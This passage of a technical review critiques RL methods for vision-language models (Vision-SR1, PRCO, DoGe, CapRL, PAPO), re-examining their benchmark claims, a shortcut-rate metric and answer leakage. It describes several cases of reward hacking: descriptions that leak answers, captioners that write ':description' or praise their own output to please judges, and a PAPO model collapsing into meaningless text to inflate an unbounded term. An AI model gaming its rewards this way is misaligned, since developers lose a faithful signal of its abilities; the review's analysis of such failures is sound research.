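The same 3B model appears to have lost 11.1 points on MathVision compared with its untrained version, which reportedly scored 40.4. That starting score is doubtful because it is well above the untrained 7B model's 31.9, and Miao and colleagues measured only 22.5 for the untrained 3B model. By their figures, Vision-SR1 improved the 3B model by about three points.

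### What the visual reward added

Vision-SR1 averaged 1.2 points higher at 3B and 1.8 points higher at 7B than the version that writes descriptions without a visual reward. This comparison gives a better estimate of the reward's effect than a comparison with answer-only training. It doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the version without the reward also lacked the separate advantages, but separate advantages would have little purpose without a second reward.

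At 7B, most of the increase comes from VisNumBench, where the score rose from 35.7 to 43.5. The average over the other six benchmarks rose by only 0.8 points. Answer-only training, which uses no descriptions, had already reached 43.0 on VisNumBench, so writing descriptions seems to have lowered the score there and the visual reward to have restored it. The 7B model lost 2.1 points on MMMU-Pro when it trained with the visual reward.

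Li and colleagues write that their description prompt alone improves performance by 1.0 point on average, but their tables show a gain of 0.5 at 3B and a loss of 0.3 at 7B. The tables give a single score for each model without error bars, so differences this small could easily come from the randomness of training.

Better reasoning could explain part of the remaining gain, as it did for models trained on gray canvases. Li and colleagues tested their models on four text-only benchmarks. At 7B, Vision-SR1 beat answer-only training by 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and by 2.1 and 2.6 points on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500. It scored 0.4 points lower on SuperGPQA, another general test. Its average text-only gain of about 1.8 points was slightly larger than its gain on the visual benchmarks. At 3B, the text-only gain averaged 1.0 point, compared with 1.7 on the visual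 benchmarks.

Li and colleagues present these results as a benefit, since training on images often makes a model worse at text-only tasks. At 7B, for example, the MATH-500 score fell from 73.4 to 68.2 after answer-only training, but only to 70.8 after Vision-SR1. But if a method improves answers without an image, that same improvement can raise scores with an image, and these results don't separate this effect from better perception.

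ViLP tests language shortcuts more directly. It pairs each question with some images that fit the answer the text suggests and others that the model must look at to answer correctly. Vision-SR1 scored slightly higher than answer-only training, with 52.6 against 51.3 on Qwen 7B and 59.3 against 58.2 on MiMo. On OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, its gain over answer-only training was 13.1 points on Qwen and 2.3 on MiMo, so the benefit for spatial questions depends heavily on the model.

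Li and colleagues also measured the model's attention to image tokens. After training, attention was 10.2% higher in one early layer and 9.2% higher in one late layer, but lower in the middle layers. They compared Vision-SR1 only with the untrained model, so the change could be an effect of reinforcement learning in general. A model can also attend more to an image without interpreting it more accurately. They give the sample size as 1,000 images in one sentence and 50 in another.

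### The Language Shortcut Rate

To measure guessing itself, Li and colleagues introduced the Language Shortcut Rate (LSR). They take the description from each response and give it to Gemini-2.5-Flash together with the question but without the image. If Gemini reaches the correct answer, the description counts as correct. If not, it counts as incorrect. The rate is

LSR = (responses with an incorrect description and a correct answer) / (all responses)

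A rate of zero would mean that every correct answer came with a description from which Gemini could reproduce it. These are the rates in percent, with and without the visual reward:

| Benchmark | 3B without | 3B with | 7B without | 7B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 9.0 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| MMMU | 9.6 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 11.9 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| VisNumBench | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
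| MathVerse | 11.4 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| MathVision | 9.2 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| HallusionBench | 8.5 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Average as reported | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| Mean of the seven rows | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

The visual reward lowered the reported average rate by 1.0 point at 3B and 0.3 at 7B, but the rate rose on two benchmarks at 3B and on three at 7B. The largest increase was 2.6 points, or about 18 responses, for the 7B model on RealWorldQA, a set of about 700 photographs taken mostly from vehicles.

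The reported averages also don't match the rows above them. The plain mean of those rows falls by 0.7 points at 3B and does not change at 7B. Li and colleagues may have weighted the benchmarks, but the averages in their accuracy tables are plain means. The evidence for fewer shortcuts at 7B therefore depends on an average whose calculation they don't explain.

The denominator also allows a model's LSR to fall simply because the model got worse, since a model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to be right with a bad description. Dividing by the number of correct answers avoids this. On VisNumBench, the 7B model's LSR rose from 3.9% to 4.2%, but its accuracy rose much more, so the share of correct answers without a sufficient description fell from about 11% to 10%. On RealWorldQA, the same share rose from 16% to 19%. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, it fell slightly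 for both models, from 19% to 17% at 3B and from 17.4% to 16.7% at 7B. These shares assume that the correct answers in the two sets of results are the same.

### What Gemini's failure proves

If Gemini cannot answer from a description, the model may have guessed, or it may have looked at the image again while reasoning, which the prompt allows. For example, it could write an incomplete description, then find GE = 10 in the diagram and calculate the right answer. The LSR would count this as a shortcut even though the model used the image properly.

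Gemini can also fail on a good description, especially when the problem is hard. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly and always describes the necessary evidence. If Gemini fails on 15% of the descriptions for the correctly answered questions, the LSR is 7.5% even though the model took no shortcuts. Most of the rates in the table are between 5% and 12%, so such errors could account for a large part of them.

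A correct answer from Gemini is also weak evidence that the description can replace the image, because Gemini may not need the description. If Gemini does as well on MMMU without images as the models Yuan and colleagues tested, it will answer about half of the questions correctly even when the description is useless. The LSR will miss every shortcut on those questions, which are the ones where shortcuts are easiest. A description that gives away the answer will also pass.

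An outside judge has the advantage of detecting wording that only the policy can interpret, which scoring the descriptions with the policy itself could not do. The policy could in principle develop such wording because it both writes and reads the descriptions during training. Gemini would fail on this wording, and the LSR would rise.

Two controls would make the rate much easier to interpret. Giving Gemini the questions without descriptions would show how often it succeeds unaided, and giving it human-checked descriptions would show how often it fails despite good evidence. For the remaining responses, people could compare the descriptions with the images, since neither the LSR nor the visual reward measures whether a description is true.

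### Why replace external labels?

Li and colleagues have given different reasons for having the model generate its own visual reward. In their first abstract and the ICLR abstract, they cited drift and the reward hacking it can cause. In the revised abstract of April 2026, they instead argued that external visual reward models need additional GPUs, while Vision-SR1 adds no GPU overhead beyond standard training. The revised paper's introduction keeps the claim about drift. Hugging Face's page lists "bias and heavy latency" as further drawbacks of external rewards.

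The efficiency argument is easier to defend, because Vision-SR1 needs no second model in memory, while Perception-R1 needs a judge with 32 billion parameters throughout training. Vision-SR1's second pass probably takes less compute than its first because it doesn't process an image, but it still has to generate a new chain of reasoning for every description. The claim on Hugging Face's page that the feedback comes "with no latency" is therefore too strong if it refers to total training time.

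The paper does not test for drift. Li and colleagues list an overall score of 45.2 for Perception-R1 and 52.2 for their own 7B model, but the two models were trained on different data. More than half of the 7-point gap comes from VisNumBench, where Perception-R1 scored 15.9 and Vision-SR1 scored 43.5. On the two mathematics benchmarks, which are closest to Perception-R1's training data, the gaps are 2.4 and 0.5 points.

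Li and colleagues say they did not retrain Perception-R1 on their data because the source of its labels was undisclosed. Xiao and colleagues identify the source as Gemini-2.5-Pro, so others could now make the comparison. But a better score for Vision-SR1 would not show that drift was the reason, because the two rewards also differ in what they measure.

A cleaner test would change only Vision-SR1's reader, the model that answers questions from the descriptions. One run would use the current policy, as Vision-SR1 does now, and the other would use a frozen copy of the starting model. A difference between the final models would show whether an adapting reader helps. It could help for reasons other than drift, for instance because a stronger reader makes fewer mistakes.

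### A later comparison

Miao and colleagues later tested the released Vision-SR1 models alongside Perception-R1 and their own GRPO baseline. They used one evaluation setup for all models and followed each model's official prompt. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, five of them mathematical:

| Model | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL | 34.88 | 42.45 |
| GRPO | 37.97 | 45.46 |
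| Perception-R1 | – | 45.46 |
| Vision-SR1 | 38.81 | 44.93 |

Vision-SR1 is 0.84 points ahead of GRPO at 3B, but 0.53 points behind both GRPO and Perception-R1 at 7B. Its clear lead over Perception-R1 in Li and colleagues' table therefore does not hold with different benchmarks and a different setup.

This does not show that the self-reward fails, because Miao and colleagues trained their GRPO baseline on ViRL39K, a set of 39,000 visual reasoning questions, while the Vision-SR1 models were trained on Li and colleagues' own data. The scores suggest that this difference matters, since the 7B Vision-SR1 model was behind GRPO on all five mathematics benchmarks but ahead on the three general ones. Miao and colleagues were also proposing a competing method, although that gave them no obvious reason to favour one baseline over another.

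Vision-SR1's ranking below Perception-R1 is also fragile. Vision-SR1 was ahead on five of the eight benchmarks but 9.3 points behind on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark that Miao and colleagues scored by its strict measure. Without WeMath, Vision-SR1 would have led by about 0.7 points on average.

The MathVerse results cast more doubt on the claim that Vision-SR1 improves perception. MathVerse presents each problem in several versions with different amounts of text, and Li and colleagues reported that the 7B model's score rose from 49.2 to 54.5. Miao and colleagues used only the version in which the whole problem is in the picture. The untrained model scored 43.02 and Vision-SR1 scored 42.76, a difference of two questions out of 788. The two papers used different prompts and scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the gain did not appear on the version where the model depends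 most on the image. On MMMU-Pro, where Miao and colleagues also put the questions inside the pictures, Vision-SR1 improved the score from 35.49 to 41.38, while GRPO reached 39.01.

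## PRCO: stopping the description from giving away the answer

Vision-SR1's visual reward is vulnerable to answer leakage. If the description of the image reveals the answer, the reward for describing the image becomes a reward for the final answer. PRCO, which Miao and colleagues introduced in March 2026, gives a description no reward if a separate language model finds that it reveals the answer.

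### One question, three descriptions

The invented bar chart used earlier shows sales of 40 in 2021, 55 in 2022 and 48 in 2023. The question is now how much sales rose from 2021 to 2022, and the options are A) 5, B) 10, C) 15 and D) 20. A model that cannot see the chart answers eight times from each of three descriptions. Each description's reward is the share of its eight answers that are correct, and its advantage is that reward minus the mean reward of the three descriptions.

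| Description | Correct answers | Reward without check | Advantage | Reward with check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2021 bar is at 40 and the 2022 bar is at 55." | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.25 | 0.875 | +0.58 |
| "The 2021 bar is at 45 and the 2022 bar is at 55." | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.29 |
| "The answer is C." | 8 of 8 | 1 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.29 |

Without a leakage check, the bare answer scores highest because the reader doesn't have to do the subtraction and can't get it wrong. Training would then make the bare answer more likely than the description with the evidence. With the check, only the description with the evidence has a positive advantage.

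The model can write "The answer is C" without reading the chart. A blind guess among the four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time, so the model can again rely on language shortcuts when it writes the description.

### An observer and a solver

PRCO uses one policy in two roles, each with its own prompt. As the observer, it sees the image and the question and writes a description of the relevant evidence. As the solver, it receives the question, the description and, for most of training, the image, and gives the answer.

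For each question the observer writes four descriptions, and the solver answers eight times from each. The reward for description k is

r_k = (1 − L_k) × (c_k,1 + … + c_k,8) / 8

where L_k is 1 if the checker finds leakage and 0 otherwise, and each c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The solver's own reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus up to 0.1 for correct formatting.

PRCO compares each description's reward with those of the other descriptions, and each answer's reward only with those of other answers to the same description. It trains the solver on the answers to one description per question, preferably one whose answers received different rewards. The two roles write separate responses, so the description's advantage never applies to the answer's tokens. It is unclear whether this is also true of Vision-SR1. PRCO's roles still share all their weights, so updating either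 one can affect both.

Like RLOO, PRCO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a difference of one answer out of eight does not become a large advantage.

For the first 40 of 200 training steps, the solver does not get the image. Suppose it could see the chart and answered correctly six times out of eight, whatever the description said. All four descriptions would earn 0.75 and have an advantage of zero, so the observer would learn nothing. When Miao and colleagues gave the solver the image from the start, the differences between description rewards shrank rapidly. After step 40, the solver gets the image with an instruction to consult it only when the description is not enough, but the reward does not enforce that instruction.

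### The checker is an outside judge

The leakage checker is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a different model from the Qwen2.5-VL policies in the main experiments. PRCO's reward is only partly self-generated because it depends on this separate model and on known answers. A policy can learn to exploit leaks that a fixed checker misses. For example, an observer might write "A, B and D do not fit", or state an intermediate result that leaves the solver almost nothing to do.

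The checker receives the question and the description but not the image or the correct answer. It can detect when a description gives an answer, but not when the description is false. In the example, the description that misreads the bar loses its reward only because the solver gets the wrong result. As in Vision-SR1, a false detail that leaves the result unchanged does not reduce the reward.

Leakage is also hard to define. If the question is "What were sales in 2022?", then "The 2022 bar is at 55" is both the best possible evidence and the answer. A strict checker would give every useful description zero, while a lenient one would accept a bare "55". The observer's prompt asks for relevant counts and comparisons but forbids the final answer, even though a count or comparison can itself be the answer. The checker's prompt, as printed in the paper, omits the rules for deciding such cases.

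The distinction is clearer when the question needs several steps. In one example from the paper, the question is how many objects remain after removing all big gray matte things and all small metallic cylinders. The observer lists eight objects with their size, colour, material and shape, including a small brown matte cylinder. The solver removes three objects, keeps the brown cylinder and answers 5. If the observer had left out the materials, the solver could not have known which cylinders to remove.

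### Gains and ablations

These are the average scores on the eight benchmarks that Miao and colleagues also used to re-evaluate Vision-SR1:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.88 | 42.45 | 52.41 |
| GRPO | 37.97 | 45.46 | 59.75 |
| DAPO | 41.23 | 47.41 | 61.79 |
| PRCO, updating only the observer | 36.49 | 44.52 | – |
| PRCO, updating only the solver | 41.56 | 48.19 | – |
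| PRCO without the warm-up | 41.86 | 47.16 | – |
| PRCO | 42.53 | 49.63 | 63.05 |

PRCO gained 7.65 points over the untrained 3B model and 7.18 over the untrained 7B model. It uses several features from DAPO, so DAPO is a fairer baseline than plain GRPO. PRCO's gains over DAPO are 1.3 points at 3B, 2.2 at 7B and 1.3 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

Even this comparison favours PRCO somewhat, because PRCO generates more text. Miao and colleagues point out that PRCO with four solver answers per description beats DAPO with 12 answers per question. But PRCO writes four descriptions per question, so it generates 16 answers plus the descriptions. It also writes a description before answering at test time.

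Most of the improvement comes from training the solver. Adding observer updates to solver updates raised the average by 0.97 points at 3B and 1.44 at 7B. These are the best estimates of how much rewarding the descriptions contributes. Training only the observer improved answers by 1.6 and 2.1 points over the untrained models.

At 7B, removing the warm-up lowered PRCO's score by 2.47 points, more than removing the observer updates did, and left it slightly below DAPO. The timing of the image therefore seems at least as important as the reward for descriptions, although each score comes from a single run.

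### What removing the leakage check did

The appendix reports three further variants of the 7B model. The table separates the strictly scored WeMath from the other seven benchmarks.

| Variant | Average of all eight | WeMath | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRCO | 49.63 | 50.29 | 49.53 |
| No leakage check | 48.68 | 44.19 | 49.32 |
| Fixed model scores the descriptions | 48.22 | 45.52 | 48.61 |
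| Solver never sees the image in training | 47.74 | 43.81 | 48.30 |

Removing the check lowered the average by 0.95 points, but about four fifths of that loss came from WeMath. The average on the other seven benchmarks fell by only 0.2 points, and scores rose on MathVerse and LogicVista, a test of visual logic. All three variants scored between 43 and 46 on WeMath, so the full model's 50.29 may be partly luck.

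Miao and colleagues say that the observer is more likely to state the answer when the check is removed, but they don't report how often it does so in either case, or how often the checker is wrong. The check's small effect could mean that the observer rarely leaks the answer, since its prompt already forbids it. It could also mean that leaks are common but lower benchmark scores only slightly, or that the checker misses many of them. Having people label leaks in a few hundred descriptions from each model would help distinguish these explanations.

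In the variant with a fixed scorer, a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from the descriptions instead of the changing solver, and the average score fell by 1.41 points. This is close to the test of drift suggested above for Vision-SR1. The drop is some evidence that a changing solver helps, but not necessarily evidence of drift, since the changing solver also gets better at reasoning.

### Did the model see better?

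To find out which errors PRCO removed, Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify each wrong response on WeMath by its main type of error, given the image, question and correct answer. PRCO reduced perception errors by 39.2% and reasoning errors by 23.8% compared with the untrained 7B model. Plain GRPO reduced perception errors by 7.6%.

This is more direct evidence of better perception than a benchmark score, but the paper reports no human check of GPT-5.1's labels and no error count for DAPO, the stronger baseline. WeMath is also the benchmark where PRCO did unusually well, though a similar analysis on MathVista also found fewer perception errors.

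Another check compared the reward with ratings from GPT-5.5, which used the image to judge how accurate and informative four descriptions were for each of 200 training questions. When two descriptions differed, the reward ranked them in the same order as GPT-5.5 in 73.5% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reward clearly tracks something about the quality of descriptions, though imperfectly.

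In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Vision-SR1's reward for descriptions. They estimated how many of a model's errors on each benchmark would disappear if a stronger model described the image. If the reward mainly improved perception, giving it more weight should help most on benchmarks with many such errors, but they found no systematic pattern. Their models still scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher on average with Vision-SR1 than with GRPO on the same data, so the reward can help without clearly fixing the visual errors it targets. These results give some reason for caution about PRCO, although the study did not test it.

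### Describing before the question is known

A model that has not seen the question cannot deliberately write down its answer. *Decouple to Generalize* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called DoGe. In the first stage, the policy receives the image and any background information, but not the question, and writes an analysis. A frozen copy of the policy then answers the question four times, using the image, the question and the analysis. The reward for the analysis is the share of correct answers plus a small format bonus. In the second stage, the policy trains on the complete questions with ordinary GRPO. The cycle runs three times, with a new frozen copy each time.

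Hiding the question makes leakage harder but not impossible. If the image is a right triangle with legs marked 6 and 8, the policy may expect a question about the hypotenuse and include its length, 10, in the description. DoGe has a bigger weakness as a test of descriptions. Its frozen copy sees the image, so an empty analysis can earn a high reward if the copy can answer without it. PRCO's warm-up is meant to prevent this problem, but DoGe has no comparable period without the image.

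After three rounds, DoGe raised the average over seven benchmarks by 5.7 points for the 3B model and 2.3 for the 7B model. Its advantage over plain GRPO is less clear. At 7B, the averages over six benchmarks were 49.6 for DoGe and 49.9 for GRPO after the first round, 50.1 and 46.6 after the second, and 50.7 and 50.2 after the third. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that GRPO dropped in the second round because it exploited the reward on poor training data, but they do not identify any hacked responses. Larger outside models wrote the training questions and answers, so DoGe isn't wholly self-generated.

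A description written without the question has to cover everything someone might ask about. Yang and colleagues tested such descriptions by having four VLMs describe images in detail without seeing the questions, then answer using only their own descriptions. Across 17 benchmarks, with 200 examples from each, the models' average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when they answered with the image, depending on the model.

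This is encouraging for question-blind descriptions, but it does not mean that they contain nearly everything in the image. The comparison will show no loss if the model cannot see a detail it needs, because it will fail with the image as well as with its description, or if it can answer the question from text alone.

### A reader that cannot see

CapRL uses a separate text-only model to answer questions from the description. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM to describe images without seeing the questions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model, then answered multiple-choice questions about each image. If it answers N sampled questions, the reward is

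R = (number of correct answers) / N

The options appear in a new random order each time, so putting "The answer is C" in the description would earn no more reward than a guess, even if the describing model somehow knew which questions to expect.

This prevents the most obvious leakage from the description, but the questions can also give away the answers. A larger VLM wrote the questions, and Xing and colleagues kept those that a small VLM usually answered correctly with the image and rarely without it. When they trained on discarded questions instead, the average score over five benchmarks was 1.1 points lower. The text-only model could answer some of those questions regardless of the description, so better descriptions did not reliably earn higher rewards.

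In a comparison with other models, a fine-tuned version of the same text-only model answered questions from 11 benchmarks using only each model's descriptions. Its average score was 39.9 with descriptions from the untrained 3B model and 48.3 with descriptions from the trained one, the same as with descriptions from a 72B model. Training with rewards from VLM judges worked much worse. One judge gave higher rewards to short descriptions, and the policy eventually wrote only ":description". Another gave higher rewards to long ones, and the policy filled its descriptions with irrelevant text and praise for their quality.

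The match with the 72B model may overstate CapRL's quality, because the test closely resembles the training reward and uses nearly the same reader. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, where they replaced the descriptions in two existing image collections with CapRL's and used the results to pretrain new VLMs. Average scores on 12 benchmarks were 2.0 and 2.8 points higher than with the original descriptions.

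CapRL penalises a false statement only if it affects one of the sampled questions. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for image descriptions has led to excessive length and severe hallucinations, and it adds a separate reward for correctness. CapRL also relies more on outside models than PRCO does, using one to write the questions and another to answer them. *CapRL++* (2026) extends CapRL's kind of reward to video.

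### What words leave out

These methods all assume that text can convey the evidence a question needs. Text works well for a table, where the observer can copy the relevant column, but badly for layout, texture and fine geometry. PRCO's observer can write up to 1,024 tokens, but even with a much longer list of coordinates, the solver would have to reconstruct a drawn curve from numbers.

Descriptions also lose ordinary details. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 stored items, each with an image and enough information to answer a question, and replaced the images with descriptions. Only 60.8% of the items remained sufficient with descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, and 67.3% with descriptions by Qwen3-VL-4B. In one case, the descriptions mentioned a whiteboard but not that some of its dates were crossed out, which the question depended on.

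These losses are not directly comparable with the much smaller losses of 0.1 to 3.4 points in the study by Yang and colleagues. Every item in *Read Before You Use* was sufficient at the start, so the share of sufficient items could only fall, while a benchmark average includes questions that the model could not answer even with the image. The type of question also matters. *MemEye* (2026) found that replacing descriptions with images helped more on its visually detailed questions than on three earlier benchmarks.

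Models also differ in how well they put what they see into words. In *CaptionQA* (2025), a language model answered 33,027 questions from descriptions alone. Some VLMs with nearly identical scores on ordinary image questions wrote descriptions up to 32% less useful. A low reward can therefore mean that the model saw the evidence but described it poorly.

Hiding the image from the solver harms training most on questions where no description is good enough. Every description may then earn zero, so the observer learns nothing from the questions that depend most on vision. Giving the solver the image lets it answer some of these questions, and PRCO scored 1.9 points higher on average than the variant whose solver never saw the image in training. But when the solver can see the image, a correct answer no longer shows that the description contained the evidence.

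## PAPO and the video penalty: rewarding dependence on the image

Some methods reward a model for depending on the image without asking it for a description. They damage the image or video and check whether the model's output changes. If the output stays the same, the model probably did not depend on what was lost. PAPO blacks out patches of images, and a penalty from a researcher at the University of Sydney uses shuffled video frames. Both take their extra signal from the model's own probabilities or answers, but the main reward still requires a known correct answer to every question.

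### A ratio with no upper limit

PAPO is short for perception-aware policy optimization. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced it in July 2025, and the paper later appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. Once the policy has written a response o to a question q about an image I, PAPO blacks out a random 60% of the image's patches. It then calculates how probable the same response would have been with the damaged image:

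r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I_mask)

where π is the probability that the policy assigns. The policy does not have to write a second response, so the extra cost is moderate. Each training step took 19% longer for a 3B model and 42% longer for a 7B model.

In the chord problem, suppose the policy gives the statement "GE = 10" a probability of 0.8 with the full diagram and 0.4 when black patches cover the label. The ratio is then 2. A guess based on the wording of the question would have about the same probability in both cases, so its ratio would be near 1.

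PAPO adds the following term to the GRPO objective, with a weight γ of 0.01 or 0.02 in the main experiments:

γ (r − log r − 1)

| Ratio r | r − log r − 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 6.70 |
| 100 | 94.39 |

The term has no upper limit. The probability with the full image cannot exceed 1, but the policy can push the probability with the damaged image ever closer to 0. If the first stays at 0.8 and the second falls from 0.4 to 0.008, r rises from 2 to 100, even though the model reads the diagram no better than before.

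The incentive to raise r also grows as r rises. The term's derivative with respect to log r is r − 1, which is 1 at r = 2 and 99 at r = 100. Wang, Guo and colleagues present the term as an estimate of the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For responses sampled with the full image, however, the usual estimate has 1/r where theirs has r. The usual estimate also has no upper limit, but it reaches only 1.40 at r = 10, and its derivative never exceeds 1. If their code follows the printed formula, the term is much less stable than the divergence it is meant to estimate.

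As Ye and colleagues point out, the term is part of the objective and not of the reward, so it applies to right and wrong responses alike. In the fruit-bowl example, the policy that guessed 3 would get almost nothing from the term, as intended. But the policy that mistook a lemon for a banana could get as much as the one that counted correctly, because its answer also depended on the picture, so only the reward for correct answers distinguishes those two.

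### Perception errors and benchmark scores

Wang, Guo and colleagues trained a 3B model with GRPO and read 200 of its wrong responses on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic to see where ordinary training falls short. They attributed 67% of the errors to perception, such as matching the length x to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were reasoning errors, calculation errors, or final answers that contradicted the reasoning.

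They then trained models with and without PAPO on ViRL39K, the question set that Miao and colleagues also used for PRCO. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks, with the most visual part of MathVerse counted a second time:

| Model and algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | +2.9 |
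| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | +2.5 |

The paper reports relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% overall and 8.0% to 19.1% on the benchmarks that depend most on vision. The largest gains come from the 7B model with DAPO, whose training collapsed without PAPO. When Wang, Guo and colleagues stabilised that baseline with an entropy penalty, it scored 62.3, 0.9 points below PAPO.

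The 7B gain over GRPO also comes largely from one benchmark. Accuracy at counting objects in computer-generated scenes rose from 73.9 to 89.8, while the other eight scores rose by an average of only 1.3 points. Removing GRPO's ordinary KL penalty alone raised the 7B average to 61.3, and adding PAPO to that version raised it only to 61.5. In the same comparison at 3B, PAPO added 3.0 points, so the evidence for the smaller model is stronger.

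More direct evidence comes from a second reading of the errors, in which PAPO had 30.5% fewer perception errors than GRPO. Wang, Guo and colleagues also followed up 60 questions that the GRPO model got wrong by misreading the image. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, misread the image again on 24%, and got 25% wrong for other reasons. The paper does not explain the remaining 10%.

Some of these corrections would probably have happened anyway, because the models sample their responses and a second attempt at questions a model got wrong will usually look better. The overall cut of 30.5% is also much smaller than the improvement on the 60 questions, perhaps because PAPO misread some images that the GRPO model had read correctly. Xiao and colleagues counted both kinds of change for Perception-R1, and the same count would help here.

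Wang, Guo and colleagues found no sign that PAPO harms a model by making it rely on irrelevant images. When they attached pictures of random noise to text-only questions, PAPO scored 1.4 points higher than GRPO at 3B and 0.2 points lower at 7B.

### How the policy exploited the term

With γ = 0.02 and no further safeguards, the 7B model learned to maximise the term instead of solving problems. Its responses often began with relevant text but then turned into unrelated words, numbers and meaningless text. GPT-4.1-mini rated the relevance of responses to geometry questions, and the collapsed model's average rating was about 18% lower than that of a model trained with GRPO.

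Unrelated text helps because the ratio can vary more when a response is full of improbable tokens. Per-token KL divergence between predictions with the full and damaged images varied 8.4 times as much in the collapsed model as in the GRPO model. Because the term grows so fast, a few extreme tokens can dominate it.

The training logs give several warnings:

- The perception loss falls sharply. This loss appears to be the term with its sign reversed, so a fall means that the term itself is rising.
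- The reward for correct answers falls.
- More tokens hit GRPO's upper limit on how far one update can change their probability.
- Entropy rises with both the full and the damaged image. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means unpredictable text.

Collapse was more likely with a higher weight γ, a larger model, or a fully blacked-out image. At γ = 0.02, the 7B model collapsed but the 3B model did not. At γ = 0.04, the 3B model collapsed too, and its average score fell to 34.4, compared with 47.9 under plain GRPO. Blacking out the whole image led to faster collapse than hiding 60% of it. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that a completely black image teaches the model to depend on having some image, whatever it contains.

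The PAPO paper also tested hiding the most prominent objects, found by a separate vision model, instead of random patches. This worked less well. Hiding random patches removes much of the detail but rarely covers a whole object, so the model being trained may still have to detect which details are missing.

### Penalising entropy in both passes

Wang, Guo and colleagues tried four remedies on the collapsing 7B model:

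| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty for leaving the starting model | prevented | 60.4 |
| Entropy penalty with the full image | prevented | 61.1 |
| Entropy penalty with the damaged image | delayed | – |
| Entropy penalty with both | prevented | 61.7 |

PAPO penalizes entropy in both passes because it had risen in both during collapse. The penalty on the full-image pass discourages the improbable text itself, while the penalty on the damaged-image pass discourages the easiest way to raise r, which is for the policy to make its own response improbable. A stronger KL penalty also prevents collapse, but it restrains useful changes along with harmful ones.

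A rough calculation shows what the second penalty can do. PAPO estimates entropy from the log probability of the response. If η is the weight of the penalty, it pushes the log probability with the damaged image up with strength η, while the perception term pushes it down with strength γ(r − 1). The two balance at

r = 1 + η/γ

With γ = 0.02 and η = 0.05, the values in the final 7B model, the entropy penalty and the perception term balance at r = 3.5. Below that the penalty is stronger, and above it the perception term dominates and keeps getting stronger as r rises. With η = 0.01, they balance at only 1.5, and the model did collapse late in training. This calculation uses the printed formula and ignores the rest of the objective, but it fits the finding that the penalty fails when γ is large. The penalty makes a runaway less likely but doesn't cap the perception term.

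Using both penalties scored 0.5 points higher than using one, but in what appear to be single runs, so the ranking by score is uncertain. The stronger reason to include the full-image penalty is that the damaged-image penalty alone did not prevent collapse.

The overall average can also hide the problem. The model that collapsed with η = 0.01 still averaged 59.4, higher than plain GRPO's 58.8. It had the best counting score, 92.5, but averaged only 55.2 on the other benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for GRPO.

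### Which words should depend on the image?

Most words in a response need not depend on the image. Once the model has written down its measurements, words such as "therefore" and the steps of a calculation should depend little on it. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* reports that only a small fraction of tokens depend strongly on the image, but PAPO applies its term to every token.

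Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* that a model can satisfy the term by shifting all its probabilities whenever it detects damage to the picture, so the shift doesn't show whether a particular visual claim depended on the picture. They tested this with a model that infers emotions from video and sound. In one test, they measured how many of the cues that people had noted also appeared in the model's reasoning. In another, they blanked out the video or the sound and asked the model whether the missing input contained something, such as a frown, that the remaining input suggested.

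| Training | Cues recalled | Correct with video hidden | Correct with sound hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for cues | 62.6% | 64.8% | 39.4% |
| The same with PAPO's term | 58.3% | 62.0% | 34.6% |
| The same with a term for evidence tokens only | 70.4% | 76.4% | 50.6% |

PAPO made all three results worse, while restricting the term to words about visible or audible evidence improved them. This supports the criticism, but the task differs from the ones PAPO was designed for, and Han and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. The tests with hidden input also count every "yes" as an error, so a model that had just become more likely to say "no" would score better.

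To find the evidence tokens, their remedy compares the response with visual and audible cues that GPT-5 extracted from reference explanations. PAPO needs no such labels, which is one of its main attractions.

Gao and colleagues combine their own masking term with a penalty for changes in the policy's output after a mild disturbance that leaves the image content readable. A policy that reacted to any damage would therefore incur the penalty. Neither part checks whether the model read the image correctly.

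### A penalty for answers that survive shuffling

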